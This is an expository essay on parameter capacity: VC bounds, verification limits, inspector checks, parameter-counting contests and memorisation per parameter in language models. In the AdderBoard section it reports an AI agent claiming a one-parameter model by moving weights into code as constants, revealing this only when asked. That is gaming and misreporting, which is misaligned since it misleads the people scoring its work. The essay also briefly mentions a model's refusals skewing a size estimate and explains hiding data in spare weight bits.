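The zeta entries follow Padgett and Speissegger (2025), in *Definability of complex functions in o-minimal structures*. They proved that zeta is tame on any strip where the imaginary part of the input is bounded, but not on regions of unlimited height where the real part of the input is above 2, at least alongside the other functions they consider. Voronin's theorem implies that zeta isn't tame in his strip either. From a fixed point in the strip, suitable vertical shifts bring zeta close to 1 and to −1 at ever greater heights, so its real part changes sign infinitely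 often.

Bareilles and colleagues went through a survey of 400 activation functions and estimated that about 89% are tame. Another 5% involve fractional derivatives and are harder to classify, although the main example is tame with the settings used in practice. The remaining 6% use sine or cosine on the whole real line.

### Why tame networks have finite VC dimension

Suppose a network with one input labels the input + when its output is positive, and the inputs labelled + form at most K separate pieces whatever the weights. For any 2K + 1 points in a row, the alternating labels +, −, +, …, −, + need K + 1 separate pieces, so no choice of weights can produce them. The VC dimension is therefore at most 2K. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) uses this argument.

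The same K has to work for every choice of weights. A basic theorem about o-minimal collections guarantees this for tame families, but the rule based on sin(ax) is not tame. For inputs between 0 and 1, a = 101π gives 51 separate pieces, and larger values of a give more. The number of pieces is finite for each a but grows without limit as a increases, so no single K works for every a.

For networks with several inputs, *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) traces the result to a more general theorem in logic. *On sample complexity of neural networks* (2019) explains that if a family has finite VC dimension d, the number of ways it can label n points grows no faster than n^d, whereas the number of possible labellings is 2^n. If d is 10, a family can label 1,000 points in at most about 2.7 × 10^23 ways, so 78 bits are enough to specify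 one. This holds even if the parameters have infinitely many digits.

For a tame decoder, the content claim therefore holds even with unlimited precision, as long as we count only yes-or-no answers. It fails if someone can read an output to unlimited accuracy, because a network could output one of its weights with all its digits.

A network of fixed size that can approximate every continuous function can produce any labelling of any number of points, so it has infinite VC dimension and at least one of its activations isn't tame. Maiorov and Pinkus's activation isn't tame, even though its graph rises without waves. Its slope, however, varies endlessly. An inspector therefore can't recognise a tame activation by its general shape. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) makes a similar point with variants of the sigmoid and of softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. These variants belong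 to standard classes of activations but aren't tame, because they contain a function whose zeros between −2 and −1 form a Cantor set.

A model that uses an endlessly oscillating function doesn't necessarily have unlimited capacity, though. For example, a rule that labels x as + when sin x is greater than a parameter c has a VC dimension of 1. Raising c only removes points from the + side, so the rule can't label two points in all four ways. A model can use sine to store unlimited data only when a parameter controls how fast the sine oscillates or how far along the wave the model evaluates it.

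### Bounds for ReLU and sigmoid networks

Tameness shows that the VC dimension is finite but not how large it is. For ReLU networks, Peter Bartlett, Nick Harvey, Christopher Liaw and Abbas Mehrabian found nearly exact limits. With W weights in L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times

W L log W,

and some networks reach a constant times W L log(W/L). The upper bound comes from fixing the inputs and treating the output as a function of the weights. Each output is then made of polynomial pieces whose degree grows with the number of layers. Polynomials of limited degree in W variables can produce only a limited number of combinations of signs.

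For a network with a million weights in 100 layers, W L log₂ W is about two billion, or 2,000 labels per weight. If each weight has 16 bits, the counting bound caps the VC dimension at 16 million, so ordinary precision limits this network much more tightly than its architecture does.

For sigmoid networks with W weights and k neurons, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre proved an upper bound on the order of W²k², which is at most on the order of W⁴ because k is normally less than W. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag showed that some sigmoid networks reach the order of W². Ignoring constants, with 1,000 weights and 100 neurons the upper bound is about 10 billion and the lower bound is about one million. Both are finite no matter how many digits the weights have.

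### How deep ReLU networks read digits

Bit extraction, in which successive layers double a number and remove its leading bit, lets ReLU networks imitate Boué's decoder for a limited number of steps. To read the leading bit of a weight w between 0 and 1, a network can compute

ReLU(c(2w − 1) + 1) − ReLU(c(2w − 1)).

This is 1 if 2w is at least 1, and 0 if 2w is at most 1 − 1/c. Take w = 0.101 in binary, which is 0.625, and c = 4:

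- Doubling w gives 1.25. The two ReLUs give 2 and 1, so the bit is 1, and 0.25 is left.
- Doubling again gives 0.5. Both ReLUs give 0, so the bit is 0, and 0.5 is left.
- Doubling once more gives 1. The ReLUs give 1 and 0, so the bit is 1, and nothing is left.

Depth limits this process because each bit takes a few layers, and so does precision. If w has m bits, 2w can be as close to 1 as 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) and still have a leading bit of 0, so the slope c must be at least 2^(m−1). Boué's dataset of 1,000 values at 8 bits each would take thousands of layers and a slope of about 2^7999.

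*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) uses bit extraction to construct networks that can memorise any N labelled points, provided the points are not too close together, with a number of parameters roughly proportional to √N. Bartlett and colleagues' bound implies that no ReLU network can do much better, because the number of layers L is at most about the number of parameters W, so the VC dimension is at most about W² log W.

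The construction first projects the points onto a line, so that a single number identifies each one. It then divides them into about √N groups of √N points and encodes each group in two very long numbers, one listing the points' positions and the other their labels. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for the input's group. It reads the list of positions one entry at a time, compares each with the input, and outputs the matching label.

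In Vardi and colleagues' construction, the reading stage needs a width of 12, a depth of 3nρ + 2n + 2, and numbers of nρ + 2 bits, where n is the number of points in a group and each position or label takes at most ρ bits. For 10,000 points in groups of 100, with 40 bits for each position, this stage has 12,202 layers and uses 4,002-bit numbers. Each layer has room for 156 weights and biases, or about 1.9 million in total, far more than the number of points. The construction saves parameters only for much larger datasets.

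A network with √N parameters needs about √N bits in each one to memorise N arbitrary yes-or-no labels, because of the counting bound. If every parameter has 16 bits, the network needs at least N/16 parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) refines the reading stage by processing the bits in successive groups, with separate settings for the group size and the extraction depth. This changes the shape of the network but not the total number of bits it has to store.

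### What an algorithm can decide about a formula

An inspector may want to know more about a formula than its capacity, such as whether its output ever crosses some limit or whether a suspicious term is always zero. A class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if a single algorithm can answer every question in the class correctly in finite time.

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any question about real numbers that involves only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical connectives. This is no longer true once sine is allowed. In 1968 Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from rational numbers, π, log 2 and a variable x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials, sine, absolute values and composition. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x.

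The source of the difficulty is that sine can pick out the whole numbers, since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. Suppose P is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The equation P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers if and only if

P(x₁, …, x_n)² + sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πx_n) = 0

has a solution in real numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether every such polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Richardson, writing two years earlier, had to rely on a similar result for equations with exponentials.

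Richardson's expressions have only one variable, so he also had to pack all n variables into one. Functions such as x sin x and x sin(x³) swing more and more widely as x grows. Composing them gives n functions of x that, at some value of x, all come as close as desired to any n chosen numbers. The same kind of packing lets one parameter store a dataset, but here it makes a question about one variable as hard as a question about n variables.

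Later mathematicians showed that much simpler expressions are enough. In 2003 Miklós Laczkovich removed π and reduced the use of composition. His expressions combine whole numbers, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x sin(xⁿ)), for any positive whole number n, by addition, subtraction and multiplication. No algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it is ever positive or whether it is ever zero. These expressions are all elementary, so avoiding non-elementary functions doesn't make a formula easier to check.

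### Verifying networks

Researchers who verify neural networks similarly ask whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. The answer depends heavily on the activation function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) compares several cases.

With ReLU, the problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed violation is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that is guaranteed to find one quickly in every network. Each ReLU is either on or off. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is linear, and standard methods can search efficiently for a forbidden output. But n neurons have up to 2^n on–off patterns, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10^90 for 300. Trying every pattern always gives the answer, so the problem is decidable.

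Nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh. Isac and colleagues proved that, for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one related activation, this question is equivalent to *Tarski's exponential function problem*, which asks whether arithmetic on the real numbers stays decidable when the exponential function is added. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the problem as open. Wilkie's theorem doesn't solve it, because knowing that a set has finitely many pieces doesn't provide a way to compute them. *Verisig* (2018) shows that sigmoid networks are verifiable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. It also proves, under mild assumptions but without the conjecture, that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are verifiable.

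Exact verification is undecidable in general for networks that use sine. Isac and colleagues note that this holds for arithmetic with both exponentials and sine, and it can be proved directly for networks whose neurons can either take the sine of their input or square it. Squaring allows multiplication, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Requiring one input to lie between 3 and 4 and to have a sine of zero forces it to equal π. The network can then test whether its other inputs are whole numbers that solve a given polynomial equation. A verifier that worked for all such networks could therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can do. Bareilles and colleagues note that exact optimisation with trigonometric functions is undecidable even when the range of the variables is limited.

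Verification can be much easier if it allows a small margin of error. If the inputs have a limited range and the output has a known maximum slope, a verifier can check a fine enough grid of inputs and bound the output between them. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a robust version of verification is NP-complete for a class of activations that includes every smooth one in modern use. Exact verification is much harder for several of them. Steeper slopes require a finer grid, so a model that hides data in late digits takes a lot of computation to check this way.

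### What these limits mean for an inspector

Undecidability applies to a whole class of formulas and does not make any particular formula opaque. Boué's formula contains a sine, yet anyone who has it can see exactly how it works. Nobody needs a general algorithm to show that sin²x + cos²x − 1 is always zero. Real computers also use finitely many digits, so a program could in principle test every possible input, and the obstacle is the number of inputs rather than undecidability.

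However, an inspector can't promise to determine what every submitted formula does. A designer could include a term that has an effect only if some polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and choose an equation that nobody knows how to solve. The inspector could still refuse to approve the model, or accept only decoders made from a short list of permitted functions, because neither rule requires an algorithm that works for every formula.

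An inspector with full access to the parameters and the decoder could make several useful checks:

- Read the code of each activation function, and not only plot it, because a catalogue like Maiorov and Pinkus's can be hidden in tiny variations of a smooth curve. If the activations are all tame, the VC bounds apply.
- Find the highest frequency that each sine or cosine can reach over the permitted inputs and parameters. In the sin(ax) construction with points at 1/2, 1/4 and so on, limiting a/π to a million leaves room for only 19 labels. In a ReLU network, the corresponding check is how much successive layers can magnify a small difference.
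- Count the digits of every constant, including those in the code. A constant of 8,000 bits stands out among 32-bit numbers. It may be harmless, since a short program can produce π to any length, but no algorithm can always tell whether a random-looking string has a short source.
- Round the parameters and compare the outputs across the whole range of inputs. Rounding Boué's parameter to double precision preserved the first seven values, so testing only those would have shown nothing wrong. The inspector could also insist on using the rounded model, which the counting bound then limits.

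These checks can reveal or remove information stored in extra digits, but they don't show what a model does with the digits it keeps. Results in cryptography also show limits on what inspection can guarantee, even for models made of ordinary functions at ordinary precision.

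## Two contests that counted size in different ways

Counting a model's parameters requires deciding which numbers in the program are parameters and which belong to the decoder. Two public contests in 2026 handled this differently. AdderBoard ranked models by parameter count alone, while OpenAI's Parameter Golf limited the combined size of the weights and code in bytes.

Most entries in both contests were *transformers*, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as digits or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its *attention* layers let each position take a weighted average of information from other positions.

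### AdderBoard

In early 2026 the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone, with one leaderboard for trained models and another for models with weights set by hand. By April the trained record was 62 parameters and the hand-set record was 10. Both models answered every test question correctly. Papailiopoulos attributes the gap to people being able to choose weights that training might not find.

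*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained model with 57 parameters, although the April leaderboard listed only Zarechnev's earlier 67-parameter model. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a 5-parameter adder that an AI agent designed in eight minutes for $1.05. Ganesan puts the previous best at 10 parameters under strict counting, or at a disputed 6.

A line of ordinary code can add two numbers with no parameters, so the contest needs a rule to keep addition out of the code. Papailiopoulos's test is whether the same inference code would work for a different task with different weights. The program that runs the model may only feed each predicted digit back in to get the next one. It may not pair up digits or keep track of carries, and the network's own code may not loop over digits.

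This serves the same purpose as the counting bound's condition that the decoder be fixed in advance. But entrants only partly meet that condition, because they design the architecture knowing the task. The contest allows custom *positional encodings*, which tell the network where each token is in the sequence, and doesn't count them if they are fixed.

If the two numbers being added have ten digits each and a symbol separates them, digits with the same place value are 11 positions apart. An encoding that repeats every 11 positions gives both digits the same code, so attention can pair them by matching codes. Papailiopoulos lists this pairing as one of the three things an adder must do, along with adding each pair and passing on carries. Several entries and Ganesan's model use an encoding with period 11, and the number 11 adds nothing to their parameter counts.

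### Inside a 36-parameter adder

An entrant called alexlitz held eighth place among the hand-set models with 36 parameters, and explained the design in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The model reads a problem such as 7650676663+0149460439= and writes the answer, 07800137102, from left to right. It works as follows:

- One part of the first attention layer responds only to the markers: the start of the sequence, the plus sign and the equals sign. Its attention to a marker falls tenfold with each further position, so the digits after a marker get scales in the ratio 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on. These are their place values.
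- The model multiplies each digit by its scale, counting the answer digits already written as negative.
- The second attention layer averages these products. Apart from a factor that the model calculates separately, the average is the part of the sum still to be written.
- The model compares this remainder with each candidate digit plus a half, at the current scale, and outputs the closest candidate.

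For example, after the model has written 07, it has 800,137,102 left, or about 8.00137 hundred million. The candidate 8 stands for 8.5, which is 0.49863 away, and 7 stands for 7.5, which is 0.50137 away, so the model writes 8. The last digit of the answer needs separate rounding.

The sum has to fit in a single intermediate value, which takes at least 11 decimal digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven. Near 7.8 billion, adjacent 32-bit values are 512 apart, so the sum would lose its final digits. alexlitz therefore used 64-bit arithmetic. The model packs many digits into one number, as Cantor did when he merged coordinates, but that number is a value computed as the model runs, not a parameter.

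### What the count leaves out

What counts as a parameter is "obviously opinion", in alexlitz's words. The same basic design can have very different sizes:

| Counting rule or change | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Count every nonzero weight | 95 |
| Leave out weights that only copy a value unchanged | 36 |
| Also reuse part of the digit representation for the candidate digits | 28 |
| Use a second kind of positional encoding for some of the attention | about 22 |
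| Also leave out the numbers that represent the tokens | about 12 |

None of these figures includes the rate at which attention falls with distance, although alexlitz concedes that it arguably should count. This rate builds in the decimal system, because attention falls tenfold with each position. If it halved instead, the scales would be powers of two. The figures also leave out the positions of the zeros among the weights and the choice of 64-bit numbers.

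A later version in *TinyAdder* has nine parameters. Repeated values are counted once, and the code generates the digits 0 to 9 with a standard command instead of storing them. According to a comment at the top of the file, this is pushing the rules. At 64 bits each, the nine parameters take 72 bytes, about as much as the one-line title above that comment, so almost all of the model's description is in the code.

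Ganesan's agent took this further and reported a model with only one parameter in the next session, although Ganesan's scoring system gave no extra credit for going below six. The agent had spent two and a half minutes turning four of the weights into constants in the Python code. The model still needed all five numbers, so strict counting brought the total back to five. When asked what a reviewer might object to, the agent disclosed the trick.

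A rival contest run by the investment firm Paradigm closes some of these gaps. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the organisers run the loop that generates the answer, and they count frozen parameters and stored tables of constants as well as trained weights. A constant typed directly into the code is neither a parameter nor a stored table, so the count as described would still not include it. The code file can be as large as 1 MB, 12,500 times the size of ten 64-bit parameters.

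A suitable architecture can also let a model work with far fewer parameters. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu replaced attention with layers that combine only neighbouring positions. Liu estimated that about ten parameters should be enough in theory, though the model that learned to add had 181. Liu admitted that this choice of architecture "might be a bit cheating", but argued that a good researcher should search over architectures too. AdderBoard's rules require attention, so the model would not qualify.

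### How the trained adders work

We have an explanation of the 36-parameter model because alexlitz chose every number in it for a reason. Nobody chooses a trained model's weights individually, so someone has to work out afterwards what they do. alexlitz doubted that training could find the hand-set solution, partly because that solution relies on very large values and 64-bit precision.

Zarechnev, who lists the AI model Claude as a co-author, began with another entrant's 242-parameter design and reduced it in 12 steps, often using the trained weights to decide what to remove next. In the 74-parameter version, for instance, training had set the size of the positional code to 3.56 and its slope to 0.17. Zarechnev fixed these at 3.5 and 0.15 and also fixed two other numbers, which lowered the count by four. Apart from some rounding, this only moved information from the parameters into the decoder.

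Sharing weights, by contrast, shortens the description of the model. In the 57-parameter version, one table of ten weights prepares the digits for attention, carries the network's corrections back into the calculation, and helps choose the output. Zarechnev had previously used a separate table for the corrections, and removing it saved ten parameters.

*67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes how the previous version works. Three parameters place the ten digits evenly along an arc of a circle, with larger digits higher up. To produce each digit of the answer, attention averages two input digits with roughly equal weights, so the height of the average indicates their sum. Two neurons then detect whether the sum has reached ten, which means there is a carry.

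This can't be the whole mechanism. In 9999999999 + 1, only the last pair of digits adds up to ten. Every other pair adds up to nine and passes on a carry only because it receives one. A model that checked only whether the neighbouring pair reached ten would get about 35% of random ten-digit sums wrong, but this one got all 10,010 test problems right.

The missing information could come from the digits already written. These models write the answer starting with the units, so when they work on one column they already have the answer for the previous one. If that column contained 7 and 2 and its answer was 0, a carry must have come in and another must go out. In a paper that Zarechnev, writing as evindor, calls a weekend project on the project's page, Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter model passes carries through its own answers. But the paper's introduction says that a one-layer model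 can't do this and must look ahead at the input digits instead. So it is still unclear how the model handles carries, despite its small size.

An earlier and larger model also had trouble with carries. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez worked out how a one-layer transformer added five-digit numbers. They found that it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry runs through every column.

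Liu's model is easier to interpret in one respect. Its first layer learned similar weights for the two digits in each column, and the weights across neighbouring columns are in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, which anyone who knows how addition works can recognise as place value. This is possible because the architecture applies each weight to a fixed position relative to the digit being calculated.

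### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entrants had to train a language model in ten minutes on eight high-end Nvidia chips. The training code and compressed weights could total at most 16 MB, or 128 million bits. The score was the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions, so lower was better. The contest resembled Rissanen's minimum description length principle, which adds the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with it, but the contest capped the first length and scored only the second.

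OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom mentioned using AI coding agents. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that the best verified entry by the deadline needed 1.058 bits per byte of text, 13.6% less than the starting model's 1.2244.

Under this limit, nobody gains by moving a weight into the code, because both count toward the total. Ganesan's agent could not have improved its position by turning four weights into constants. The limit would also restrict Boué's single parameter to about 38 million decimal digits, and an index into a catalogue stored in an activation function would also take up space. *constraints and scoring*, a participant's notes on the contest, warns that a clever method can fail because it needs too much code or too many stored exceptions.

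Entrants could choose between more parameters and more precise ones. If we ignore the code and any compression, 16 MB holds 16 million weights at 8 bits each, or about 21 million at 6 bits. Switching from 8 to 6 bits freed about 4 MB, which entrants used to add two layers and widen parts of the existing ones. Plain rounding to 6 bits damaged accuracy, so they simulated the rounding during training to let the network adapt.

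Paudel and Sheshappanavar concluded that 6 bits made the best use of the space. Entries with one-bit weights scored 0.071 bits per byte worse on average than the others. The comparison is observational, and the entries differed in many other ways, so the exact figure means little. Still, a contest that counted only parameters would have given entrants no reason to use fewer bits than the maximum.

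Both AdderBoard and Parameter Golf reward reusing weights. Many Parameter Golf entries ran the same layers several times, which added computation but no bytes for weights. The byte limit also rewards regularity in the weights, which doesn't affect a parameter count. Replacing one general-purpose compression program with a better one left more room for the model without changing any weights.

*N-gram models*, a much older technique, show the difference between the two kinds of limit most clearly. An n-gram model predicts what comes next by counting what followed the same short sequence before. It has no learned parameters, only tables of counts, so a parameter limit would let entrants add tables of any size. In Parameter Golf, any table supplied with the model had to fit within the 16 MB. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. Those that combined a neural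 network with one type of n-gram model scored 0.080 better on average, by far the largest advantage of any technique.

A byte limit works only if information can't get in some other way. According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, any training data a model uses during evaluation must fit within the limit. Some entries adjusted their weights while reading the test text, which added information that wasn't in the original 16 MB. OpenAI accepted an entry that learned only from passages it had already been scored on. A model that learned from a passage before being scored on it would see the answers in advance. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into them.

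The contest didn't require entrants to explain their models. Paudel and Sheshappanavar could compare 84 techniques because entrants described what they had built, but those descriptions cover the architecture and training, not what the millions of resulting weights do.

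## What trained language models store in each parameter

Boué calculated the digits of his one parameter from the data, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters by gradient descent. When researchers doubled the precision of every weight in small language models, the models could memorise about 9% more. If training packed data into digits as Boué's formula does, they could have memorised roughly twice as much.

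### Memorising random data

Memorization is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model can predict a sentence either by having stored it or by having learned patterns of English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one only by having stored something about it.

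A model that assigns probability p to a sequence can compress it to −log₂ p bits, and the reduction in bits measures how much the model has memorised. For example, suppose a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits to store without the model. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the sequence compresses to 64 bits, so the model has memorised the other 640.

Morris and colleagues trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Its weights took up 110 million bits, at 16 bits each.

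Repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so 16 extra bits of precision added about a third of a bit of memory. These figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best setting, but they are direct evidence of how much this kind of training stores.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier, in 2024, estimated about 2 bits per parameter. They used invented biographies instead of random tokens and counted the facts that a model could recall. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to another family of small transformers, using random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. The 3.6 figure therefore depends on the architecture and the task, but all three results are far below the 16 or 32 bits that the formats provide.

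At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, if the rate holds for models hundreds of times larger than those in the experiment. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 500 tokens for each bit it could memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored details of individual passages until they reached their capacity. With still more data, they stored less about each passage and predicted unseen text better.

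### What rounding removes

*Quantisation* means rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, which directly tests whether the late digits matter. They do matter in Boué's parameter, because rounding it destroys most of the data.

Trained language models lose much less when their parameters are rounded. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models still held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after rounding to 8 bits, but only about 0.7 after rounding to 4 bits. Four bits could hold 2 bits of knowledge, but simple rounding doesn't pack information efficiently. Training had spread the knowledge across many weights in a form that needed more than 4 bits of precision in each.

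Models can use fewer bits per weight if the rounding is applied during training. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model with 2 billion parameters whose main weight matrices contain only −1, 0 and 1. Each of these weights can store at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so by the counting bound the matrices cannot memorise 3.6 bits of random data per weight. The model still performed about as well on standard tests as ordinary models of similar size, so good performance on those tests doesn't require that much storage.

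*ParetoQ* (2025) compared models whose weights were rounded to between 1 and 4 bits and then trained further. Models with 3 bits or more per weight stayed close to the originals, while those with 2 bits or fewer had to develop substantially different internal representations. In Parameter Golf, 6-bit weights did best.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data per parameter lost more accuracy when their weights were rounded after training. A natural interpretation is that longer training makes use of finer differences between weights. But these differences take up only a few extra bits in the middle of each number, far less than the thousands of digits used in the constructions.

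The digits that rounding removes do contain information. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) looked for redundancy in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its rough size and seven for its finer digits. The eight size bits carried only about 2.6 bits of information, so the paper's method compressed models to about 11 bits per weight without changing their outputs at all. The sign and finer digits looked almost random, and the method could not compress them.

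A weight can therefore take 11 bits to describe even though rounding it to 8 bits would change what the model does very little. The extra bits come mostly from the random starting weights and noise during training. A compression program has to keep them because it can't distinguish the bits that matter from those that don't.

Someone could still hide data in these spare digits. If a model works equally well with 16-bit and 32-bit weights, they could overwrite the last 16 bits of every 32-bit weight with a file. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, that makes room for about 15 gigabytes. The data would barely affect the model's calculations, so reading it would require a separate program, and rounding the weights to 16 bits would erase it.

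### Why training rarely finds digit encodings

With five data values at 8 bits each, the output of Boué's formula for the fifth value swings up and down about two billion times as the parameter α goes from 0 to 1. The error on that value has a dip for each swing, and nearly all of these dips are wrong for the other four values. Gradient descent on α would follow the slope towards the nearest dip, and the slope doesn't show where the right one is.

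Training is also noisy, because it usually estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. If this noise moves α by a millionth, α crosses about 2,000 of the swings for the fifth value. Averaged over that many swings, the error is almost flat, so training has almost no slope to follow. It can still adjust the first digits of α, which affect the output slowly and smoothly.

Precision is also a limit, because a bfloat16 number has eight significant bits, enough for only one of the five values. Even with more bits, a step small enough to settle into a dip for the fifth value would be far too small to correct a mistake in the first.

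For oscillating functions of many variables, there is a proof that the difficulty goes beyond gradient descent. Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna studied it in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021). Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve, and its label is

cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩) + a little noise.

Here w is a hidden direction of length 1, ⟨w, x⟩ measures how far x extends in that direction, and γ sets how fast the cosine oscillates. The task is to learn from examples how to predict the labels.

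Suppose d = 100, γ = 20, and someone guesses a direction about 6 degrees from w. The average product of their predictions and the true labels is exp(−2π²γ² × 0.1²)/2, or about 3 × 10^(−35), compared with 1/2 for the right direction. No realistic number of examples could distinguish this guess from a completely wrong one. A random direction in 100 dimensions is almost certain to be much more than 6 degrees from w, so a search that starts at random gets no signal.

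Earlier work showed that gradient-based methods fail on such functions. Song, Zadik and Bruna proved that when γ is at least 2√d and the noise is not too small, any efficient algorithm for the task would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the assumption that no such quantum algorithm exists.

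They also showed that the noise is essential. If it is exponentially small, an algorithm based on a classic method for simplifying lattices can recover w from only d + 1 examples. The algorithm uses the late digits of the labels directly, without gradient descent. A method built for the purpose can therefore learn information in late digits in principle, but the data must be more precise than ordinary measurements and 16-bit arithmetic allow.

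The theorem assumes many dimensions, so it doesn't apply to Boué's formula. It also concerns targets that oscillate, and doesn't prove that a network trained on text could never learn to use the late digits of its parameters. The evidence that language models don't use these digits comes from the capacity measurements and from rounding. The theorem helps explain why it would be surprising if they did.

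### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

If training stores a roughly constant amount of information per parameter, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. This would be useful because most leading AI companies keep their parameter counts secret. Li (2026) tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts such as the year a minor university opened. A model can't work out that year by reasoning, so it must have stored it to answer correctly.

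The questions alone barely limit how small a model could be. A founding year takes about 9 bits once the plausible range is known, so 1,400 such answers would fit in about 3,500 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The questions are useful only as a sample of the much larger body of facts a model learns in training. Li therefore relied on a statistical pattern among 93 models of known size, in which each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li extended this trend to the models whose sizes are secret.

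The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer but had then raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their average score from about −0.39 to 0.05 but hardly changed the average for large models. This made the line fitted to models of known size too flat, so a modestly higher score led to a far larger size estimate.

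The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer was Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They offered this figure as a sign of how unreliable the method was, not as the model's true size.

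Li accepted the criticism and listed results for different scoring rules and sets of reference models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ran from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper removes the penalty for wrong answers and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, centred on 4.7 trillion. Above one trillion, the fitted line is based on only two reference points. Refusals also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, far below the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining to answer more often.

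A second method estimates a model's size from its memory of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of 37 works such as *Hamlet* and tested whether they could supply the next word. For 19 open models that use all their parameters on every token, the estimates were within a factor of two of the true sizes. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the method gives only a minimum size. That minimum was 111 billion parameters for one model that has a trillion. It was also 111 billion for GPT-4.1, whereas Li's central estimate is 2.2 trillion. The two results are consistent but leave GPT-4.1's size very uncertain.

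One of Li's findings held up much better. Among open models of the same size, those released in 2026 were no better at recalling obscure facts than those from 2023, although they were much better at reasoning. Benjamin and Lawrence reanalysed the data in several ways and got the same result each time. The result fits the idea that a parameter can store only a limited amount of arbitrary information, however good the training is. A better training method can still fit more skill into the same number of parameters.

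### How much an adapter can hold

Developers often adapt a trained model to a new purpose by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. To save memory, many freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an *adapter*. They can then share the adapter as a separate file, so people are tempted to judge what the fine-tuning did by the file's size.

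The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has one column and A has one row, the adapter has only 8,192 weights. The number of columns in B is the adapter's *rank*, and higher ranks allow more complicated changes.

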